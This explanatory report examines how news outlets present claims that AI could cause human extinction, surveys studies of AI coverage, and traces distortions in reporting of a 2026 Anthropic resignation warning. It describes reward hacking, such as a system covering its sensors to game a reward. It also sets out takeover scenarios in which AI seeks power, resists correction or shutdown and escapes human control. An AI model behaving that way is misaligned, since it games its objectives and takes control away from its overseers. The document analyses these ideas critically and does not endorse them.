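# How the news media question claims that AI could cause human extinction

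## What exactly is someone claiming who says AI could kill everyone?

An extinction claim is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could or will cause the death of all humans. Since 2023, prominent AI researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies have made such claims, often with a probability given as a percentage. Most of the claims concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, which nobody has yet built. The public hears these claims largely through the news, in headlines, quoted posts or short interviews. How well readers can judge the reasoning therefore depends a good deal on what the speaker explained and what the journalist asked.

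The best-known early example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

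In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives its core argument as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". A year later Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that was viewed more than 100 million times, though Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* as a "three-year alarm bell".

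### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Extinction means that nobody is left alive. Existential catastrophe is a wider category. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes. In the other three, humanity stagnates for good, reaches technological maturity in a form flawed beyond repair, or reaches it in good shape and ruins its prospects afterwards. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, has a shorter list: extinction and two outcomes in which people go on living, a collapse of civilisation without recovery and a dystopia without escape.

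Even extinction does not always count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early.

An AI takeover is a change in who holds power. Christiano defined it for the Toronto audience as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military (transcribed in *Driverless*, Wells, 2026). This definition doesn't require anyone to die, though Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition, or shortly afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable. He added that a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone survived. Mass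 death could also happen without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen. Converting a probability of takeover into a probability of extinction therefore requires further assumptions.

### The four parts of a claim

A complete extinction claim has an outcome, a causal scenario (the sequence of steps by which AI brings the outcome about), a time window and a probability. Public statements rarely have all four. Axios printed several of them during the September 2026 wave, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A fuller one comes from a long interview with Christiano by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Sorted by their parts, and going only by the words quoted, they look like this:

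| Speaker | Reported by | Outcome | Causal scenario | Time window | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 statement | Center for AI Safety | extinction | none | none | none |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Axios | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | none | "the next few years" | "could" |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Axios | things go "really, really badly" | none | none | 25% |
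| Geoffrey Hinton | Axios | extinction | none | none | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano | Patel | AI takeover | fast self-improvement, then loss of control | one year | nearer 10% than 1% |

Researchers call their personal probability of disaster p(doom), but they don't all mean the same thing by disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Two people who both answer "20%" may therefore disagree completely about the future, and the gap between answers of 5% and 30% may come only from counting different things as doom.

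The time window can change a number's meaning just as much. If the risk is constant from year to year, a 1% annual risk adds up to just under 10% over a decade, and a 10% annual risk adds up to about 65%. "Ten percent" with no period could mean 10% a year, 10% over a decade, or 10% over the whole future.

Claims that don't give a probability usually use a word such as "could" instead, which is true even of a one-in-a-million event. Christiano told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. This ranks AI accidents above other causes of death but doesn't give their probability. A person may die of dozens of things, so the most likely one can still have a probability well below one half.

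The scenario, meaning how AI would kill everyone, is the part of the claim most easily left out, perhaps because its absence is hard to notice. CNN wrote of the 2023 statement that "it doesn't get more straightforward and urgent than that". The statement was straightforward as a ranking of priorities, but it did not specify whether the signatories had in mind an engineered virus or a machine beyond human control, and the two call for different evidence and different remedies. The omission is no great fault, because a sentence that hundreds of people can sign has to leave something out. Interviewers can still ask signatories which scenario they mean.

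### Conditional claims and forecasts

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim in their book. Lawfare quotes them as writing that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." This leaves open whether anyone will build such a system. A forecast, by contrast, gives the overall chance that everyone will die.

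Elementary probability connects the two. Write S for "someone builds superintelligence by current methods" and E for extinction:

P(E) = P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not S) × P(not S)

Suppose someone puts P(E given S) at 95% and P(S) at 10%, which makes the risk from superintelligence 9.5%. That person agrees almost entirely with the book and still expects humanity to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares want P(S) to fall. On the book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say that the book's title does not express "complete certitude" and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. They expect death "with very high probability" if the international community does not intervene.

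A critic who argues that superintelligence is a century away disputes P(S) but not the book's thesis. To dispute the thesis, the critic has to show that people could survive a superintelligence built by present methods. This is harder because the phrase "anything remotely like" leaves unclear how different a method must be before the thesis no longer applies.

One person can also give several numbers without contradiction, because each can depend on different conditions. In Toronto, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview with Patel a few days later, Christiano put the chance for the next year alone nearer 10% than 1%, allowing for whatever precautions developers take. If they went at full speed without precautions, Christiano said, the one-year risk would be "significantly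 more than" 10%. Christiano also gave a chance of about one third that superintelligence would arrive within the year if nobody slows down, but that estimate is about a capability, not a takeover. Constantin (2026) used the one-year takeover forecast for the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and included the full-speed figure, with its condition, in the text.

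### Belief reports and claims about the world

Marks wrote in September 2026 that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". This is a belief report, a statement about what certain people believe, and it is true if they believe it, even if AI is harmless. A journalist could confirm it with a staff survey without learning anything about how AI might kill anyone. "AI could cause human extinction" is a claim about the world, and the evidence for it has to come from AI systems, the people who use them and the defences against them.

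The grammar of a sentence doesn't always show what the speaker is claiming. "I think the risk is above 10%" is worded as a report of the speaker's opinion, but people who say it are normally making a claim about the risk, so one can ask them for their reasons. Someone who reports what colleagues think can truthfully answer that it is up to the colleagues to give reasons.

The fact that people believe something is some evidence for it when they know things that others do not. Axios made this argument about the Anthropic staff, writing that "it seems reckless not to take them seriously" because they see models that the public has not seen. The same article called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is compatible with taking them seriously. Insiders can observe unreleased models and how fast they improve, but not a superintelligence. To predict what one would do, they rely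 on reasoning that outsiders can examine as well.

### The usual reasoning

Versions differ, but most arguments that AI itself will kill people run through these steps:

1. AI systems become rapidly more capable.
2. They take over the research that produces more capable AI, with ever less human involvement. This is recursive self-improvement, and it could lead to superintelligence quickly.
3. Alignment fails: developers do not manage to make the systems pursue the aims that they or their users intend.
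4. The systems acquire power and resist correction until humans can no longer control them.
5. People die, because the systems kill them or use up what they need to live.

There is a good deal of direct evidence for rapid growth. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Some versions of the argument depend more on recursive self-improvement than others. NDTV reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the danger lies in recursive self-improvement and called the risk from present models low. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), puts less emphasis on self-improvement and bases his case on AI systems that seek power. Doubts about self-improvement are therefore not enough to refute every version of the argument.

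Evidence that alignment can fail comes mostly from small experiments, and Thorstad (2026) collects several of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. In one, researchers rewarded a system for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The reward was a poor stand-in for what the researchers wanted. Another system learned in training to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A goal that had served well enough in training led to the wrong behavior in new surroundings. Thorstad grants that such errors will occur and may go undetected, but argues that no known example comes close to the degree of misalignment that the extinction argument requires.

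The step from misalignment to loss of control relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims within this idea: power may be useful for many goals, many intelligent agents may actually pursue it, and they may pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument requires the third claim, but its defenders have mostly supported the weaker ones. A person can find money useful for many goals and still not rob banks, because other things matter to them too.

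This is a serious gap in the argument, though Thorstad's evidence that AI systems have similar scruples is thin. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused. Thorstad also concedes that a system trying to disempower people would be unlikely to announce its plan.

For humans to lose control of AI, it would also have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, according to Axios. Axios cites the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that today's systems cannot cause such a loss of control.

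Even people who accept every earlier step disagree about the last one, from lost control to death. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal of its own. Christiano thinks many deaths are reasonably likely and has written, in a passage quoted by Axios, that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control over superintelligence. The death of most people would still not be extinction. Carlsmith's argument ends at disempowerment, so a reader could accept all of it and still not have a reason to think that everyone dies. Thorstad restates it as six premises: by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents; there will be strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans; this will grow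 into the full disempowerment of humanity; and such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

### What it means to scrutinise a claim

Scrutinising an extinction claim means asking what scenario leads to extinction, how the speaker arrived at the probability, what evidence supports the steps, and what would count against the claim. People disagree about how detailed a scenario the speaker should give, but AI developers already ask similar questions about their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes threat modelling, a structured process for mapping how a risk may come about, and names Meta and Anthropic among the companies that use it.

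Asking these questions does not imply disbelief, and a speaker may have good answers. A poor answer about method does not show that the risk is small, because, as Bostrom notes, being hard to quantify does not make a risk negligible.

It is often hardest to establish what evidence would count against a claim. Christiano's forecast of about a 10% chance of takeover within a year implies a 90% chance of no takeover, while a 1% forecast implies a 99% chance. A year without a takeover would therefore barely shift the odds between the two forecasters, by a factor of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The estimate of a one-third chance of superintelligence within the year is easier to test, since a year without superintelligence would weigh noticeably against it unless the industry had slowed down. An interviewer can ask for more such early signs and the date by which the speaker expects them.

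People who deny the risk should explain their claims too. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess, but Axios quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is also a claim about probability, and the quote includes no time window or method.

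## What have studies of AI news coverage measured?

Most research on AI in the news is content analysis, in which researchers collect a sample of articles or headlines, sort them into defined categories and count them. These counts can show how often journalists mention existential risk, whom they quote and whether the tone is worried or cheerful. It is harder to count whether a journalist asked how AI would kill everyone or where a percentage came from, and existing studies rarely measure this.

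### Warnings before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

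Their method comes from frame semantics, which treats a sentence as describing a type of situation with roles for the participants. In "Artists warn against AI-generated images", the verb evokes a frame called *Warning*, in which the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic. A program labelled about 420,000 frames. The researchers then selected the frames related to danger, a group that also includes deception, weapons and crime.

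The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The share of the *Warning* frame tripled. Frames that can describe something as risky without naming what it endangers grew to 1.87 times their earlier share, compared with 1.39 times for frames that must name the person or thing at risk.

Two annotators also read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other put the figures at 31% and 67.5%. The share of sentences describing very broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

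This is good evidence that journalists wrote more often about "AI risks" without saying which risks they meant. It is weaker evidence about extinction claims, because much of the new danger language concerned fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The sample also includes only sentences that name AI, so it can miss explanations. If an article calls AI a grave danger in one sentence and explains the danger in the next three, but those three refer to AI only as "it" or "the technology", the threat looks unspecified.

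### Existential risk as a share of coverage

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest source on how common the subject is. The study collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024, and retrieved the text of 42,853 of them. GPT-4o identified the articles that report effects of AI, summarised every negative effect it found, and assigned each summary to a risk category. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles, published by 157 outlets in 27 countries.

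Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the 16,312 articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2%, unsafe content in 8.29%, existential risks in 7.24% and environmental risks in 1.86%. An article could count in several categories.

The 7.24% is a share of the articles that report some harm. It is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles whose text the researchers had. The category is also wider than extinction, since it includes loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons.

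Existential risk ranked fifth among the six categories the researchers kept, but its rank among all twelve of their original broad categories is unknown. They dropped the other six because GPT-4o missed too many of the items that human coders had put there. GPT-4o also sorted items quite imperfectly in the categories they kept, so the true share for existential risk could be somewhat higher or lower.

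Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk a little more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8%. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a related study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers the same period in more detail for six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It analyzes 12,385 articles from 105 outlets. This time the researchers used seven ready-made categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published risk lists. GPT-4o matched the human coders more closely than in the 27-country study, scoring 0.90 rather than 0.60 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

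None of the seven categories is specific to extinction. A warning that AI will escape human control would presumably go under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", together with ordinary malfunctions. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, but these percentages don't measure how common extinction claims were.

The national differences were clearest for socioeconomic and environmental risks, which appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Coverage also varied with political leaning among American outlets. Right-leaning outlets reported malicious use of AI in 43.1% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 36.2%. These similar percentages don't show agreement about the threat, because the category included opposite fears. Some right-leaning outlets feared that the government would use AI to push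 a leftist agenda, while some left-leaning ones feared that AI would help to push a far-right agenda on social media. A category this broad can also combine claims that are supported by reasons with claims that aren't.

### What articles about existential risk contain

The closest thing to a study of whether articles explain the extinction scenario is a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025). Horváthová searched a newspaper database for British articles published in the six months after ChatGPT's release that discussed AI as an existential risk. The search returned 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Most of the relevant articles mentioned existential risk only in passing.

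Horváthová then read five articles closely:

- a Daily Mail feature of 2,040 words
- a short report in The Independent on the 2023 extinction statement
- a Guardian opinion piece that calls talk of extinction silly and a distraction
- a piece in The Times by two Oxford professors on how to contain AI
- an analysis from a Scottish newspaper of what AI means for Scottish politicians

In all five, Horváthová found that little of the text deals with how the catastrophe would happen. The typical pattern is a quotation from an influential person about the danger, followed by a turn to another subject such as disinformation, regulation or Scottish industry. The Daily Mail feature does mention the paper clip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI that has to make as many paper clips as possible harms humanity along the way. The Independent's report, which is 439 words long, quotes prominent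 figures and, in Horváthová's reading, presents the threat without questioning their intentions. (Questioning their intentions would still have left the scenario unexplained.)

Five articles are too few to show how common this pattern is. Horváthová chose them for variety, adding articles until new ones brought no new themes, and judged how much space they gave the scenario without measuring it. An essayist and two professors wrote two of the pieces to argue their own case, so those pieces had no interviewee to question. Horváthová states that the project grew out of opposition to the focus on distant, apocalyptic futures. Still, the result fits the rise in unspecified threats that Ryazanov and colleagues found in the same months using a very different method.

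News stories can also use a comparison in place of a scenario. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change. A comparison with nuclear weapons shows readers how bad the outcome could be but much less about how it would happen, because people launch nuclear weapons, whereas in the usual extinction argument AI acts against its makers' wishes.

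Magalhães and Smit call the main theme of the coverage "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, but nobody knows in which direction. Magalhães criticises the newspapers for this, because companies benefit when the technology they sell looks inevitable, and thinks the newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. Doing so would widen the range of speakers, but would not by itself lead someone who predicts extinction to explain why.

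### Too much alarm, or too much optimism?

Critics of AI coverage make two complaints that seem to contradict each other. Some say the news is full of doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the public mostly gets a science-fiction version of AI in which dystopia outweighs everything else. Others say journalists repeat whatever the industry tells them. Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, argues this in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

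Nielsen draws on a 2018 study of British coverage, in which J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were linked to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers there treated AI more as business than as science and rarely included critical views. A review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that evaluations of AI were mostly positive.

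Horváthová cites an analysis by Roe and Perkins of British headlines about AI from January to May 2023. The most common theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37% of the total.

Both sets of findings can be correct because they describe different articles. Most of the studies that Nielsen cites cover the period before the boom in generative AI, when a typical story might be about a new product. Roe and Perkins covered the months when technology leaders called for a pause in AI development. The findings also depend on how researchers search for articles. Horváthová looked for articles about existential risk and found a good deal of alarm in them, but such articles are a small minority of the 27-country sample.

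The growth in coverage also gives both sides more articles to complain about. In Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, the monthly average rose from 132 articles before ChatGPT's release to 842 afterwards. Their percentages imply that the number containing danger language rose more than sevenfold, from about 50 a month to about 377, while the number without it rose more than fivefold, from about 82 to about 465.

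Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, analysed 1,682 headlines published between June 2022 and May 2023 in one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after ChatGPT's release, but negative sentiment rose by about 59% and positive sentiment fell by about 26%. Their index of "AI anxiety" rose by 61% in the regional newspapers and fell by 7% in the national ones, which included The New York Times and Le Monde.

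The index, however, combines nine features of a headline, including the future tense, pronouns, ease of reading and whether AI is the one acting. A headline can therefore score higher simply because it is easier to read. The researchers also looked only at headlines, so they could not tell whether the articles explained anything.

Other studies found little sign of panic or hype. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) examined 2,056 articles about ChatGPT published by eleven Dutch news outlets between January and October 2023. They measured how much attention the outlets gave ChatGPT, how positive or negative the sentences about it were, and how large an impact was predicted in the articles, and they found no clear sign of a moral panic. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports a mostly cautious tone in three leading American dailies, with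 more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors spoke about their own tools.

Both complaints can apply to the same article. When a newspaper prints an AI company head's warning of extinction without questioning it, a study of tone counts the article as alarm and a study of sources counts it as industry influence. The Independent's report on the extinction statement, which quotes Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, is an example. Nielsen's objection that journalists take claims at face value applies to such a report just as it does to an uncritical story about a new product.

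### What the counts leave out

Suppose two newspapers quote the same scientist as saying that AI could wipe out humanity. One prints only the quotation. The other asks how this would happen, reports the scientist's answer step by step and has another expert point out the weakest step. A study that counts topics would put both articles under existential risk. A study that counts language about danger may rate the second article as more alarmist, because explaining how people would die takes more sentences about danger than a bare warning does. Careful scrutiny could therefore raise the numbers that critics cite as evidence of sensationalism.

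In the two studies by Allaham and colleagues, GPT-4o reduces each harm to a short summary and then sorts the summaries. This is a sensible way to find out which harms the news covers, but the summaries leave out most of the reasoning and don't show whether anyone questioned the person who predicted the harm.

Counting sources also doesn't show whether they addressed the argument that AI could cause extinction. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* describes a study of whom The New York Times mentioned and quoted in its AI reporting from January to March 2024, and how it portrayed people from outside the industry. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) covers the sources quoted in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, the effects of AI they discuss, and whom they hold responsible for ethical problems. More independent voices would probably help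 readers, but an outside expert who says only that extinction is "science fiction" hasn't addressed the argument, and neither has an insider who says only that the risk is 20%.

One study includes a rough measure of pushback. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* draws on 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024. According to a summary of the paper, about 6% of sentences about language models contain a negation denying that the model acts as an agent. These sentences describe what a chatbot doesn't do. They don't challenge a forecast, which a writer can do without using a negation.

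No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly coded whether journalists ask how AI would cause extinction or how a probability of extinction was estimated, though a small or very recent one may exist. This lack of research is not evidence that journalists don't ask these questions.

Filling the gap should be possible, since researchers have already examined the reasoning in the academic literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. According to Human-IST's summary of the results, *AI going rogue?* (2026), the papers contain bold claims that often lack support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Because peer-reviewed papers can leave such assumptions unstated, journalists who rely on them have more reason to ask what the assumptions are.

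A study of news articles would have to distinguish whether an article contains a scenario from whether the journalist asked for one. Some speakers explain themselves without being asked, and when a speaker doesn't answer, the published article may not mention the question. Interview transcripts are easier to code because they preserve the questions. Experiments on audiences, such as the one in AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, measure how readers respond, so they can't show whether journalists asked for a scenario.

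The studies are also limited by how old their samples are. The samples of Ryazanov and colleagues, Horváthová, and Sanguinetti and Palomo all end in May 2023, the month the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Both samples of Allaham and colleagues end in October 2024. The large sample with the latest end date, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC 2025), covers 293,729 articles about generative AI in mainstream media from January 2022 to July 2025. It ends two months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and more than a year before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Finding out how news outlets handled Coxon's warning therefore requires reading the articles themselves.

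## What happened to the September 2026 warning as news outlets repeated it?

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), he joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He stayed there for four months. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) adds that he was leaving the industry.

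### What Coxon, Hubinger and Marks wrote

Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the sentence outlets repeated most, he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources.

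Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026) quotes Coxon most fully. It includes Coxon's explanation that Anthropic carries on because its staff understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they try to get there first. Coxon also wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

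Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". In another post, he said that the risk from present models was low but that he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought.

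Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In a post written in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Marks gave as reasons that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, that AIs often misbehave severely, and that existing methods can nudge AIs towards better behavior but cannot robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", Marks wrote, it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems.

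The three statements support one another but make different claims. Coxon's best-known sentence reports a belief with a deadline at the end of the decade, which is three or four years away depending on whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030. Hubinger gave his own probability for the ten years to September 2036. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance over that period would amount to about 3.4% by the end of 2029, or 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is constant, since it depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet. The calculation only shows how much changing the deadline can matter.

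### How the deadline and the number changed

Some outlets mixed up the two periods. Novara Media, a British left-wing outlet, published Williamson's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (2026). The words quoted in the headline are not Coxon's, although Williamson quotes him correctly in the article. The mistake went beyond the headline at the technology site HotHardware, where Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) credits Coxon with a warning about the next ten years, which was Hubinger's period. Coxon also wasn't a safety researcher. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable.

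Axios made the opposite change, moving Hubinger's deadline about six years earlier. It opens its report on the three researchers by saying they warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". It then quotes Hubinger's actual words, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

Fortune published a commentary by Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, whose headline presents Coxon's report of what AI developers believe as his own prediction. This is a reasonable guess at his opinion, because he also wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. A survey of developers could settle whether his original claim is true. The headline is less accurate, but it leads to the more useful question of how AI could kill everyone by 2030.

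*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site SFist, also changed Hubinger's estimate from "more than 10%" to 10%. Hubinger had given only a lower limit, which is consistent with a risk of 11% or 60%. The article's summary also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's quoted estimate doesn't include. If he had meant the risk without safeguards, the overall risk could be far lower, because developers might put safeguards in place.

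Several outlets joined two of Hubinger's sentences into one. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and then that he put "it" above 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both combine the two in their headlines. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) also put the combined sentence in quotation marks in its headline, as if Hubinger had written it that way. Taken literally, the combined sentence gives the chance that extinction is possible, not the chance that it will happen. Few readers will have been misled, but the wording makes it easy to overlook that Hubinger never spelled out what "it" was.

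### Who held the belief, and how strongly

Most of the coverage, including reports by CBS News, Tom's Hardware and Fox Business, credited the estimate to one researcher, Hubinger. Leong's article came closest to presenting it as the company's view. Leong wrote that Hubinger "confirmed that internal teams believe AI could wipe out humanity, estimating the probability" at more than 10%. A reader could easily think that the teams had made the estimate.

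Hubinger's "we" caused a similar problem because he didn't say whether he meant his own team, Anthropic's researchers or AI developers in general. The Next Web's later article, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, changed "we" to "the company's staff". NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* called Hubinger a "company official", which made a personal post sound like an announcement. The Nightly's headline, *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*, used the plural, although only Hubinger had given a ten-year period.

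The South African site Briefly News confused the two men. Its article *Shut It Down* (2026) describes Hubinger as a former Anthropic employee who has "gone public". The headline opens with "Shut It Down" in quotation marks, but those words aren't in Hubinger's quoted post. The nearest match in the article is a joke by a TikTok commenter, who bet that people would find a way to shut AI down if it began giving billionaires' money to the poor.

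Hubinger's comment about Anthropic's lack of a plan tended to become firmer as outlets repeated it. "Not clearly on track" leaves room for doubt, but The Next Web's first article described Anthropic as "not on a path to finding one", and Leong described the company and the wider industry as "not on track". The Peak, a newsletter, reported that Coxon had resigned because the companies "have lost control of new models", which is a stronger claim than his quoted posts make, since they warn mainly about systems still to come. The writer Cal Newport went furthest, presenting the warning as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

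The Associated Press made the warning milder. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that, according to Coxon, some AI developers think the technology "could threaten human life" before the decade ends. A faulty car can threaten human life, so the phrase no longer conveys extinction. The AP article also leaves out Hubinger and his estimate. Sensationalism therefore can't explain all the changes, and haste probably explains many of them. Fox Business dated Coxon's thread to Sunday, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dated it to Monday, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) correctly dated it to late Tuesday.

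The reported size of the audience changed too. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million views, but Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can account for several.

### Which qualifications survived

Most outlets that quoted Hubinger made clear that the estimate was his own. The Next Web called it "a personal estimate, not a company forecast" and explained that subjective probabilities for unprecedented events are not measurements. It also mentioned researchers who put the risk far lower, some because they don't think the field is heading for the jump in capability that Hubinger fears. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* kept the note that Marks was writing in a personal capacity.

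Outlets dropped the remark about present models more often, though Fox Business quoted it and Maxwell summarized it. A Sky News report on the website of the radio station Gaydio included it in the second sentence. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), from India, kept both qualifications and said that the number "needs an important footnote". It also pointed out that nobody could independently verify Coxon's claim about executives' private fears.

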